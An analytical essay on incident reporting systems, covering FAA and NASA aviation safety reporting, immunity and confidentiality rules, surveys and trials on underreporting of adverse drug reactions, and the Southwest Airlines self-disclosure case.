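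Reported operational errors rose by more than 50 percent between fiscal years 2009 and 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to the new software and a new voluntary reporting programme for controllers. If these changes explained the whole increase, the old system would have missed at least a third of the errors that the new one found (0.5 ÷ 1.5).

The DOT Office of Inspector General only partly accepted the FAA's explanation. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) attributed part of the increase to a real rise in errors. The auditors' full report cited a rise at the centres that control traffic between airports, which new software could not explain because software there had already been detecting errors for years. The most serious errors, in which aircraft barely avoided a collision, also rose, from 37 in 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. The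 office told the Senate that the reason was unknown. Numbers this small can also change by chance.

These totals only allow comparisons between years, so they cannot give an underreporting rate. Calculating one would require checking the software's detections at one facility against the reports its controllers filed over the same period. Even then, people at the facility would have some influence on the count. The FAA had a category of "non-events" for incidents that staff had reviewed and decided were not losses of separation, and managers at Dallas–Fort Worth had misused their power to classify incidents.

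### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA also tried to measure events by surveying a sample of pilots. Unlike ASRS, a survey includes pilots who had nothing to report, so researchers can calculate how often events happen per flight or hour flown. NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service in 1997 and hoped to make it permanent. Its contractors surveyed 29,000 pilots between 2001 and the end of 2004, according to SpaceNews. NASA then handed the survey to a pilots' union, which replaced the telephone interviews with cheaper internet questionnaires, and the project wound down in 2007.

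The survey produced higher rates for some events than the official systems did, and people disagreed about whether this showed underreporting or faults in the survey. Two of its defenders, Dodd and Krosnick, said the data were good and ready for analysis. The Union of Concerned Scientists agreed in *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* and criticised NASA's leaders for not allowing full access to the data. It quoted Congressman Brad Miller, who doubted that pilots would have given up half an hour each unless they had something to tell. Pilots' willingness to take part makes the sample more representative, but it does not make their answers more accurate.

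The main concern in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) was the accuracy of pilots' answers. Some questions defined events vaguely, and others asked for details that a pilot would probably have known only from an analysis after the flight. A substantial fraction of the nonzero event counts were implausibly large, as were some of the reported flying hours. Pilots also rounded their figures, and nobody asked them to check their logbooks.

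Implausibly large counts inflate the survey's rates, and vague definitions probably do too, so the gap between the survey and the official figures is poor evidence of underreporting. The council advised against using the data for rates or trends, as Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, even though a pilot who exaggerates equally every year might not distort the trend. The reviewers saw only redacted data, but redaction seems unlikely to have produced the implausible answers.

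The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2009) was less critical, concluding that NASA had designed the survey project appropriately but that problems with sampling and other matters complicated the analysis. The National Research Council also accepted that a sample survey can give valid rates for events such as bird strikes and rejected take-offs. A better questionnaire might therefore have produced the independent count that aviation still lacks for many kinds of event.

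### What aviation's reputation rests on

Aviation's reputation rests on the number of reports and on what people do with them, and there is good evidence for both. ASRS had issued over 8,150 safety alerts by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). A single report can be enough to fix some faults, such as a charting error. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, which ran in different directions on the pilots' and controllers' charts. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction.

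There is much less evidence that reporting is complete. Aviation is estimated to report nearly half of all wildlife strikes, while American hospital staff reported 14 percent of harm events in the 2012 study, but the comparison favors aviation. A bird strike often leaves physical evidence and is rarely the pilot's fault, so the pilot has little to lose by reporting it. Most ASRS reports concern human mistakes, which are easier to hide and more embarrassing to admit. The promise of limited immunity gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes anyway, but without an independent count, nobody knows how many do.

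## Surveys of why people do not report, and trials of training and payment

Researchers have asked doctors, nurses, pharmacists and hospital executives why adverse events go unreported. They have also run trials comparing the number of reports from people trained to report with the number from untrained people. Nearly all of this work concerns drug reactions.

### The reasons people give

In the 1970s W.H.W. Inman, a pioneer of drug-safety monitoring in Britain, listed attitudes that stop doctors from reporting, which he called "deadly sins". Researchers have since reworded and extended the list, so published versions differ. Due (2024) lists nine in *Sins and Risks in Underreporting Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, including insecurity about whether a drug caused the harm, which was not on Inman's original list.

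García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, collected 65 studies from 36 countries and sorted the reasons for not reporting under an extended version of Inman's headings. The table gives the share of studies in which each reason appeared, and the average share of respondents in those studies who gave it.

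| Reason | Meaning | Share of studies | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what, how or where to report | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Belief that only safe drugs reach the market | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Insecurity | Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
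| No form | Reporting form not available when needed | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Belief that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| Money | Belief that reporting should earn a reward | 21.5% | 22.2% |
| Missing details | Too little information about the patient | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| No obligation | Belief that reporting is not their responsibility | 18.5% | 20.9% |
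| Fear | Fear of harming the patient or relations with the drug's maker | 10.8% | 24.5% |
| Confidentiality | Worry about the patient's or the reporter's privacy | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing back after a report | 9.2% | 29.4% |
| Ambition | Wish to publish the cases oneself | 3.1% | 15.9% |

Ignorance came up in 86 percent of studies, but that does not mean it caused 86 percent of missing reports. Due makes this mistake when he treats indifference as the cause of perhaps one reporting failure in four.

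The share of studies that mention a reason also depends on what the researchers asked. Lack of feedback came up in only 6 studies, but 29 percent of respondents in those studies named it, about the same percentage as named complacency in the 30 studies where that came up. In *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, a study of HIV treatment in Uganda, every health worker interviewed complained of getting no feedback. One said they had sent the regulator several reports of lost libido on a new drug, seen no effect and given up.

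Uncertainty about the cause came up in a third of studies, and about a third of respondents in them named it. Due traces it partly to medical training. Evidence-based medicine, which ranks kinds of evidence by how well they rule out other explanations, teaches doctors to distrust single cases. According to one of its standard handbooks, they need a comparison before they can blame a drug. Regulators, however, want doctors to report single cases without waiting for a comparison. A mistaken report about a safe drug does little harm, because the regulator will compare it with others, while missing a report of a real danger may do a good deal. Drug-safety educators therefore tell doctors "when in doubt, report".

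García-Abeijon and colleagues list confidentiality and the lack of an obligation to report as reasons that their 2009 review had not found. The evidence for confidentiality is thin, since it came up in 6 studies and had the smallest share of respondents of any reason in the table. Worry about lawsuits came up in 29 of the 45 studies in the 2009 review but only 19 of the 65 in the new one. Doctors may have become less afraid of lawsuits, or the drop may only reflect where the studies were done, since the 2009 review drew mainly on European studies and the new one mainly on Asian and African ones.

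### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Most of the 65 studies surveyed people once about reporting in general. Only three compared people who had reported a reaction with people who had not. None of the studies described the people who did not answer, although in one they made up 84 percent of those invited. People who fill in a questionnaire about reporting are probably keener on reporting than colleagues who do not.

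Li, Curtis and colleagues (2022), in *Why hospital-based healthcare professionals do not report adverse drug reactions*, surveyed 133 staff at a hospital in Sydney. Ninety-four percent agreed that they had a professional obligation to report adverse drug reactions, but only 55 (41 percent) had ever done so. Eighty-eight had come across a reaction, so at least 33 had seen one and never reported any.

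Surveys cannot easily separate causes from effects. At a Sydney hospital, staff who knew how to report to the safety committee had about 4.6 times the odds of having reported a reaction. (The odds are the number who had reported one divided by the number who had not.) Lack of knowledge may have held the others back, but people also learn how to report by doing it. Respondents can also give reasons only for not reporting reactions they noticed, so these surveys cannot measure how many reactions go unnoticed.

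Doctors give better answers when asked why they did not report a particular event. In *Medical students as adverse drug event managers, learning about side effects*, students interviewed patients and reported the reactions they found to Lareb, the Dutch drug-safety centre. The treating doctors agreed that every reaction was worth reporting, and gave 146 reasons in 56 cases for not having reported them. Half of the reasons concerned knowledge and attitudes, most often indifference, and nearly all the rest were excuses such as lack of time. Nobody mentioned money or lawsuits. Doctors may be reluctant to admit to a student that they feared being sued, but most drug reactions are nobody's fault, so a doctor reporting one has less to fear than someone reporting their own mistake.

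### What hospital executives expected

Hospital executives have more at stake, because the reports concern their own institutions. Weissman, Annas and colleagues (2005), in *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, surveyed chief executives and chief operating officers in six American states, and 203 of 320 hospitals responded. HealthDay named the states as Massachusetts and Colorado, which had compulsory reporting with some public disclosure; Pennsylvania and Florida, which had compulsory but confidential reporting; and Georgia and Texas, which had no compulsory system.

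Sixty-nine percent of the executives expected a compulsory system without confidentiality to discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own internal system, and 79 percent expected it to lead to more lawsuits. Seventy-three percent thought it would have no effect on patient safety or harm it. If they were right about internal reporting, such a system could leave hospitals knowing less about their own failures.

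The executives were making predictions, though, and they had an interest in the answer. More than 80 percent wanted the names of the hospital and the staff kept confidential. Of those who already worked under public disclosure, 22 percent were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4 to 6 percent elsewhere. Experience with disclosure may have eased their concerns, or disclosure laws may have been easier to pass in states where hospitals were less opposed. Weissman and colleagues did not count internal reports in any state, so the survey does not show whether mandates reduce them.

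When given hypothetical cases, over 90 percent of the executives said their hospital would tell the state about an incident involving serious injury. Far fewer said it would report moderate or minor injuries, even ones it would disclose to the patient. The inspector general's later study found that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 harm events they were required to report. The two figures cover different hospitals, years and kinds of harm, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that executives overestimate how often their hospitals would report.

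### Training trials in Portugal and Spain

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it measures what people do. Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, grouped Portuguese doctors into 15 clusters. They randomly chose 4 clusters, containing 1,388 doctors, for training and used the 5,063 doctors in the other 11 for comparison. Randomising whole clusters makes it less likely that trained doctors will pass what they learned to the comparison group. The training was a one-hour presentation at a staff meeting, with a reminder card and a report form.

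*The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* (Kronenfeld, Gamsu and colleagues, 2019) gives the trial's underlying rates. Reports from trained doctors rose about 13-fold, from 7.6 to 100.2 per 1,000 doctor-years, while reports from untrained doctors rose about 1.3-fold, from 11.3 to 14.5. The training therefore increased reporting roughly tenfold (13.2 ÷ 1.3). Reports of unexpected reactions, which regulators particularly want, rose about 30-fold, but they were so rare to begin with that the true increase could be anywhere from 5-fold to 200-fold.

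The baseline was very low, however. At 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctor-years, the average doctor would file one report every 132 years, and at the higher rate one every 10 years. Suppose, for illustration, that each doctor sees one reportable reaction a month. A thousand doctors would then see 12,000 a year, and the share they reported would have risen from 0.06 percent to 0.8 percent, so more than 99 percent would still have gone unreported. If each doctor saw only two reactions a year, the reported share would have risen from 0.4 percent to 5 percent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because the trial counted reports but not the reactions that occurred.

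The training was still useful to the regulator. The 1,388 trained doctors would send about 139 reports a year instead of 11, so a regulator waiting for a third report of a rare reaction would get it in roughly a tenth of the time. The visits didn't change the law, so unless the presentation reassured doctors about lawsuits, fear of being sued, one of the reasons doctors give for not reporting, cannot have held back the extra reports.

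*Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with four later ones. The last column compares reports from the trained and untrained groups, where 1 means no effect.

| Trial | Trained group | Effect on reports (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese doctors, 2006 | 1,388, staff-meeting visit | 10.23 (3.81–27.51) |
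| Portuguese pharmacists, 2008 | 342, group session and printed material | 5.87 (1.98–17.39) |
| Portuguese pharmacists, 2011 | 364, workshop or telephone call | 3.22 (1.33–7.80) |
| Portuguese doctors, 2012 | 1,034, workshop | 3.97 (3.86–4.08) |
| Portuguese doctors, 2012 | 438, telephone call | 1.02 (1.00–1.04) |
| Spanish doctors, 2015 | 2,120, group session and printed material | 1.65 (1.08–2.53) |

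The pooled odds ratio was 4.74, with an interval of 2.46 to 9.12. Because reports are so rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of reporting rates, so training raised reporting nearly fivefold on average.

That average is a poor forecast for any new programme. The trials' results ranged from no effect to a tenfold increase, and I², which estimates how much of the variation between trials goes beyond chance, was 93 percent. The interval around 4.74 reflects uncertainty about the average, not the range of effects that the next hospital should expect. All five trials took place in Portugal or Spain and had Figueiras as a co-author, so nobody independent of that group has reproduced the pooled result. The interval for the 2012 workshop trial is implausibly narrow for a trial with about 1,000 trained doctors. When Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues left that trial out, the pooled odds ratio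 rose to 6.06.

Later trials found smaller effects. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, found the smallest gain from a face-to-face session, even though they followed doctors for only eight months, which left the effect less time to fade than in the earlier trials. This may be partly because their comparison group could attend a standard course on drug safety. The first trial may also have overstated the effect, as first trials often do, or Spanish doctors may have been harder to persuade.

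The kind of contact seems to matter. In the 2012 trial, which compared two methods directly, an hour's workshop raised reporting about fourfold, while a telephone call of three to eight minutes hardly raised it. Swedish researchers sent information letters to 77 primary care units three times over nine months and detected no difference in reporting between these units and 74 that received no letters. Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues rank workshops above programmes that combined a group session with printed material, but the interval for the combined programmes, 0.97 to 27.26, is too wide to support a ranking.

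### How quickly the effect fades

In the first four months after the Portuguese visits, trained doctors reported at 28 times the rate of the others. The ratio then fell but stayed above 1 for the first year. Across the three trials with workshops, the odds ratio was 17.0 at four months, 4.0 at eight, 3.5 at twelve and 3.1 at sixteen. Programmes that combined sessions with printed material showed no steady decline, but their odds ratios varied widely (8.5, 3.1, 4.0 and 7.3) and the early ones are very uncertain.

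Reporting can also stop completely after a programme ends. Kronenfeld and colleagues ran a three-month programme of lectures, posters and weekly text messages in the children's division of an Israeli hospital. The division had reported no reactions in the year before. Staff sent 46 reports during the programme, 20 in the next six months and none in the six months after that, although Israeli hospital doctors had a legal duty to report severe reactions throughout. The study had no comparison group, but it is hard to explain a rise from zero and a return to zero by anything other than the programme.

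Doctors are unlikely to forget within a year that a reporting scheme exists, so the decay probably has more to do with attention than with knowledge. Kronenfeld and colleagues describe an earlier hospital programme that supports this. It put a yellow reporting card in each patient's chart and had someone remind doctors regularly, and reports rose about fivefold in three months. When the spoken reminders stopped, reports fell quickly, although the cards stayed in the charts.

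If attention is the problem, a form that takes less effort might have a more lasting effect than a lecture. *How to promote adverse drug reaction reports using information systems* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Silva and colleagues, 2016) combined seven projects that used online forms, links in patient records or e-mails. Reports roughly doubled overall, with increases in single projects ranging from 25 percent to 5.4-fold. These figures compare reports before and after each change, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. The largest rise, from 30 reports to 162, came from a system in Denmark that completed the report for doctors who asked for help. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 15 of the 20 doctors surveyed chose a report generated from the patient's record as an important way to raise reporting. Fewer of them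 chose training, which was the most popular choice among health workers overall.

### An odds ratio of 74

Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, randomly chose one of three Israeli hospitals for a five-month programme of lectures, posters, online learning, text messages and twice-weekly ward visits. The other two served as controls. After adjusting for differences between staff, the odds of reporting a reaction were 74 times as high among staff at the chosen hospital as among staff at the controls (confidence interval 21 to 260).

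The ratio is so large partly because almost nobody in the control group reported. At the hospital that received the programme, 86 of 207 staff reported a reaction, which gives odds of 0.71 (86 ÷ 121). Ignoring the adjustments, an odds ratio of 74 implies that only about 2 of the 226 control staff did so. If two more control nurses had reported a reaction, the ratio would have dropped from about 80 (with 2 reporters) to about 40.

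The hospital chosen for training also had an easier way to report. During the study, its staff could write reports in paper binders on their wards, while staff at the control hospitals had only the health ministry's website. Staff at the chosen hospital filed 285 of their 288 reports in the binders. Through the website, which all the hospitals could use, they sent 3 reports and the control hospitals sent 48. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of training from that of the binders. Choosing one of three hospitals at random also does little to balance the groups, and the interval was calculated as if staff in the same hospital reported independently of one another.

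Reporting fell back almost to its starting level in the nine months after the programme, and ended lower than in the control hospitals. The binders alone were evidently not enough to sustain reporting. Staff called the telephone and a website the most convenient ways to report but used paper for 99 percent of their reports, so their stated preferences would have been a bad guide to designing the programme.

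### Payment

People who say they have no time to report might find it if they were paid, but survey results are mixed on whether payment would encourage reporting. In *Community pharmacists' knowledge and perspectives of reporting adverse drug reactions in Australia*, about 65 percent of respondents agreed that payment would encourage them to report, and those who complained of lacking time were more likely to agree. Staff at the Sydney hospital were neutral about incentives, and the Israeli staff rated payment the least desirable way to encourage reporting. Health professionals may understate the appeal of money because wanting a fee for a safety report looks bad.

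Hospitals in Ireland and Spain have tried paying doctors for reports, and reporting rose in both countries. Neither study was randomised. Both compared reporting before and after the payments began, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the rise, and the Spanish programme also included meetings about drug safety. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite payment as effective. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* credits better reporting in hospitals to "economic incentives and/or educational activities", without separating the effect of payment from that of education.

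Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues excluded every study that involved economic incentives, so their pooled figure does not measure the effect of payment. A randomised trial of payment would be fairly easy to design, since a health service could pay for reports in some districts and not in others.

Unlike training, a flat fee per report rewards people for sending many reports, and the easiest ones to write describe common, mild reactions that regulators already know about. Some of the Ugandan health workers proposed paying only for good-quality reports, which would reduce this problem but require someone to judge each report. Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues thought reporters should not receive material rewards at all.

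### What the trials left out

All 11 trials that Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues reviewed tested teaching, information or reminders, and none tested immunity, anonymity or penalties. Their search covered only educational programmes, so it would have missed any trial of legal protection.

The strongest evidence in the field therefore concerns people who did not know about reporting, did not think of it or did not get round to it. An AI developer's engineers may be in that position when they first see something odd in a log, and training and regular reminders could help them. These measures are unlikely to have much effect on executives who know that an incident is reportable and would rather keep it quiet. Immunity, confidentiality and legal penalties might influence those executives, but the evidence on them comes mostly from comparing reports before and after a rule changed.

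## Immunity and confidentiality: before-and-after evidence

Since 1968 the FAA has granted immunity to people who report safety events, withdrawn it, granted it again and then narrowed it. The number of reports before and after each change gives some idea of how much protection matters to pilots. The most useful comparisons are those in which one feature of a scheme changed and the rest stayed much the same, because the FAA did not run these changes as experiments.

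### The near-miss scheme of 1968 to 1971

In January 1968 the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report revealed a violation. Many such incidents had gone unreported because the people involved feared enforcement, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968). The agency extended the policy several times and ended it on 31 December 1971.

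Reported near misses averaged 1,620 a year while the immunity lasted and fell to 231 in 1972, according to McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*. Actual near misses are very unlikely to have fallen by 86 percent in a year, so most of the drop must have come from people not reporting them. The FAA still asked for reports in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) and said its response would be "positive rather than disciplinary", but pilots evidently did not regard that assurance as a substitute for immunity.

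The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The FAA cancelled its reporting form at the same time as the immunity. McKenzie and Shughart list their figures from 1972 onwards under a heading about scheduled domestic flights, but do not say whether the earlier average covers the same flights. They also warn that near-miss counts respond to press and congressional attention. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) describes the same collapse. Eisenbraun writes that the FAA abandoned the scheme because it was learning nothing useful from it, and that the immunity ended after about a year, but the FAA's circulars show that the immunity lasted four years.

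### The FAA's second attempt and the move to NASA

The FAA tried again after the TWA crash of December 1974, with a new scheme covering incidents from May 1975. Under the *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), anyone involved in a violation could send the agency a written report within five days, and the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the sender asked, the FAA would also protect their identity as far as the law allowed.

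Despite these generous terms, few people used the scheme. Eisenbraun attributes this to distrust of the FAA. People who had contributed to its earlier study of near midair collisions believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data, and most aviation organisations opposed the new scheme.

The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. The waiver stayed almost the same, still covering everyone involved, with the same exclusions and a five-day limit. The main change was that reports now went to an agency that could not punish anyone and had promised not to tell the FAA who had sent them. Aviation organisations also agreed to recommend the scheme to their members, after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database.

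Reports rose about tenfold after NASA replaced the FAA as their recipient, according to testimony to Congress by ASRS supporters. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, so the FAA's scheme had presumably been receiving about 150 a quarter. Immunity cannot explain the increase, because pilots already had it. The independent recipient and the organisations' endorsement are much better explanations. Immunity may still have been necessary, but it was not enough while reports went to the agency that could punish the people who sent them.

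William Reynard, who directed ASRS, distinguished two kinds of protection. Use immunity means the authorities cannot use a report as evidence against its author. Transactional immunity means they will not punish the author for the reported event, even if they learn of it another way. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard thought that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but could not succeed without use immunity.

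### The dispute over immunity in 1979

In March 1979, Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, objected that transactional immunity shields people who have done wrong. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. He proposed abolishing the waiver but keeping the confidentiality. His proposal would also have kept use immunity, so the FAA could have punished only violations it had learned about independently.

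Bond had some evidence that the waiver weakened enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the waiver prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also said that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified.

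John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the enforcement figures. He found that in about 28 percent of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA within the allowed 45 days whether anyone had reported the incident. He traced another 40 percent to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If he was right, the waiver was responsible for only about a third of the blocked cases.

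ASRS's managers checked a sample of the FAA's queries from 1978. Of about 3,300 queries, only 175 concerned an incident that someone had reported to NASA. In 21 of those 175 cases, the waiver did not apply, for instance because the violation was deliberate, but the FAA's staff seemed not to know that they could have gone ahead with enforcement.

Defenders of the waiver also pointed out that only about 3 percent of reports concerned matters the FAA was pursuing. That suggests abuse was rare, but it also weakens their claim that immunity was the main reason people reported, since most of them turned out not to need it. People could not have known this when they filed, however. Pilots who are unsure whether an error broke a rule, or whether a controller noticed it, may file a report in case they need immunity.

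The two sides compromised, and new terms took effect on 1 July 1979. Previously, one report had protected everyone involved and ended the FAA's investigation. The new terms limited the waiver to people who could prove they had filed a report themselves, though they now had ten days to do it. The FAA could complete its investigation and record a violation, and anyone with an earlier violation on record lost the waiver.

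The defenders had warned that reports might fall if the FAA cut back immunity. Before the change, NASA received somewhat more than 5,000 reports a year. By 1997 it received 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Some of that growth was duplication, because a captain and a first officer who had made the same mistake now each needed a report, but this might double the number of reports and could hardly increase it sixfold. Air traffic also grew, and more pilots learned about the system. The record cannot rule out a temporary drop after 1979, but it shows that a reporting system can thrive with much narrower immunity than its supporters thought essential.

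### What a pilot gets for reporting

The current rules are close to the 1979 compromise. Gabriel Accascina, who once filed a report under them, describes the incident in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), an article about AI incident reporting. Accascina was flying near controlled airspace when another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear of it. Accascina understood "cleared" and briefly cut through a corner of the airspace.

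A pilot in this position can send NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), if the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the pilot's name attached. Otherwise, once an analyst has asked any questions, NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name on it and mails that strip back without keeping a copy.

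Meanwhile the controller may have told the FAA about the airspace violation. The FAA can investigate, and it can formally find that the pilot broke the rules. It cannot ask NASA for the report or use it as evidence. If the pilot produces the stamped strip, the FAA will impose neither a fine nor a suspension of the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent; and
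- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The waiver therefore removes the penalty but not the finding. A finding also disqualifies the pilot from another waiver for five years, so a pilot cannot repeatedly break rules and file reports to escape the consequences.

These exclusions answer most of Bond's objection. Someone who flies recklessly on purpose, commits a crime or causes an accident gets no waiver. The remaining leniency is for people who made an honest mistake and had a clean record, and the public loses little by not fining them.

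The exclusions also make the protection less predictable. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, refused a waiver because it held that the pilot's conduct, though not deliberate, was not inadvertent either. A pilot cannot always tell in advance whether a mistake will count as inadvertent. Filing a report is still safe unless it describes a crime or an accident, because the FAA cannot otherwise use it, whether or not the waiver applies. An accident is likely to come to the authorities' attention anyway.

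Pilots seem to trust these protections. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. By the mid-1990s ASRS had received over 297,000 reports, and more than 70 percent of them described human errors, often the writer's own. Reynard thought compulsory systems might collect more reports, but that those reports would be less informative. That worry is reasonable, but no compulsory system covers the same events as ASRS, so nobody can test it by comparing the two.

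### Denmark's compulsory and confidential system

In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that combined a legal duty to report aviation incidents with protection for the people reporting them. The law guaranteed pilots and air traffic controllers immunity from penalties, kept their reports confidential, and made it an offence to break that confidentiality. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, describes the law in *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which is based on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who led incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider.

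Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity, the confidentiality and the penalty for leaks together, and any of them could have increased reporting. Controllers who had never thought of reporting a minor incident may have started because the law now required it. Others may have wanted to report for years but feared punishment. Publicity about the new law would have reminded both groups. Even so, safety researchers often treat Denmark as proof that protection increases reporting. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) cites Nørbjerg's article to support the claim that reporting has risen hugely in every system that became confidential.

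The features may also work better together than separately. A controller who must report but has no immunity has to choose between breaking the law and providing evidence of their own mistake. Under the Danish law, reporting is the safer choice, particularly if a colleague or a radar recording might reveal the incident later. This is a good argument for combining the features, but one country's before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each contributes. To find out, Denmark would have needed to introduce them one at a time, or in some control centres before others.

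### What people write when they fear punishment

A count of reports also doesn't measure how truthful they are. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* followed an unnamed organisation for two years as it stopped punishing people for the incidents they reported. The organisation employed 1,400 people, including 400 front-line operators. Under the old system, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who usually reprimanded or retrained them. About six months into the study, the organisation let operators report instead to a safety team of fellow operators, and only that team could link an incident to a person.

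The number of reports rose, and they became more detailed. But operators had readily confessed to errors under the old system, because a quick admission satisfied the manager and ended the questions, so the organisation learned little from their reports. One operator told the researchers, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and said the manager had encouraged this.

In interviews, operators said they had become more willing to report mainly because they felt they could "make a difference", rather than because punishment had ended. This calls for some caution, since people may not like to admit that fear had kept them quiet, and the researchers worked closely with the new safety team. The change also replaced a manager with a colleague who understood the job, so the study cannot separate the effect of confidentiality from that of a better listener. Reynard's experience supports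 the operators' account, though. He believed that most people would stop reporting to ASRS if they saw no results, so NASA returned each strip with a letter of thanks and the latest issue of its safety newsletter.

### Why ASRS does not accept anonymous reports

Anonymous reporting may encourage people who are afraid to report, because nobody can leak a name they never had, but it prevents analysts from calling reporters back. In 1979, ASRS's analysts wanted to call back about 16 percent of reporters because further details would make their reports more useful. They reached about 70 percent of those people, and so got more information on roughly one report in nine (0.16 × 0.7), which they could not have done if the reports had been anonymous.

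Anonymity also prevents a system from acknowledging a report or telling the reporter whether it led to anything. Anonymity complicates immunity too. A pilot claims the FAA's waiver by showing the strip that NASA stamped and returned, and NASA could not return a strip to somebody it could not identify.

Confidentiality gives up some security to avoid these losses, and it works only if people believe the promise. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* warns that reporting has dropped sharply or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose people who had contributed to a confidential system. This is probably why Denmark made leaks an offence and why NASA deletes names as soon as it has finished with them, after which a court cannot order it to hand them over.

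Anonymous reporting might suit a workplace where workers trust no one to receive their reports, or one where a description of the hazard is enough to act on. When the aim is to learn why someone made a mistake, being able to ask the reporter questions usually matters more than anonymity. NASA also runs a confidential system for railway workers, and organisations in health care, firefighting and cybersecurity have set up reporting systems after seeing ASRS.

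### When the airline reports itself

ASRS protects individuals, but companies are responsible for many violations. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that finds it has broken a rule can avoid a penalty by telling the FAA and stopping the violation at once. Unlike ASRS reports, these disclosures go straight to the regulator. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* notes that the FAA does not have to accept them, and can shut a company down if it doubts the company's competence. An airline therefore takes a greater risk by disclosing a violation than a pilot does by reporting one to ASRS.

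The scheme could also fail by being too lenient, as it did with Southwest Airlines. The FAA required airlines to inspect older Boeing 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. Southwest said it discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had broken this rule, and it told an FAA maintenance inspector the next day. The inspector did not tell the airline to ground the affected aircraft, which made another 1,451 flights over nine days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General.

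The same inspector encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure to avoid a penalty, and the FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. According to the inspector general's dates, the aircraft were still flying passengers then. The FAA had therefore granted the airline protection while the violation continued, which the FAA's own rules did not allow.

Other FAA inspectors had warned their managers for nearly three years that Southwest's system for tracking such inspections was unreliable. A congressional committee found that an FAA maintenance supervisor had repeatedly vetoed the inspectors' attempts to take strong enforcement action (AINonline, 2008). Inspectors responsible for other airlines told the committee that FAA managers were "too close to airline management". The case became public because two inspectors blew the whistle.

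In response, the FAA announced that senior airline officials would have to make disclosures themselves. It also promised stricter ethical standards for inspectors and a way for them to raise concerns quickly at a higher level, according to Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses*. In March 2010 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2010), which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, reported another case to the president and Congress. The Department of Transportation had confirmed that the FAA had, for the second time, knowingly let Southwest disclose a violation and keep flying the unsafe aircraft.

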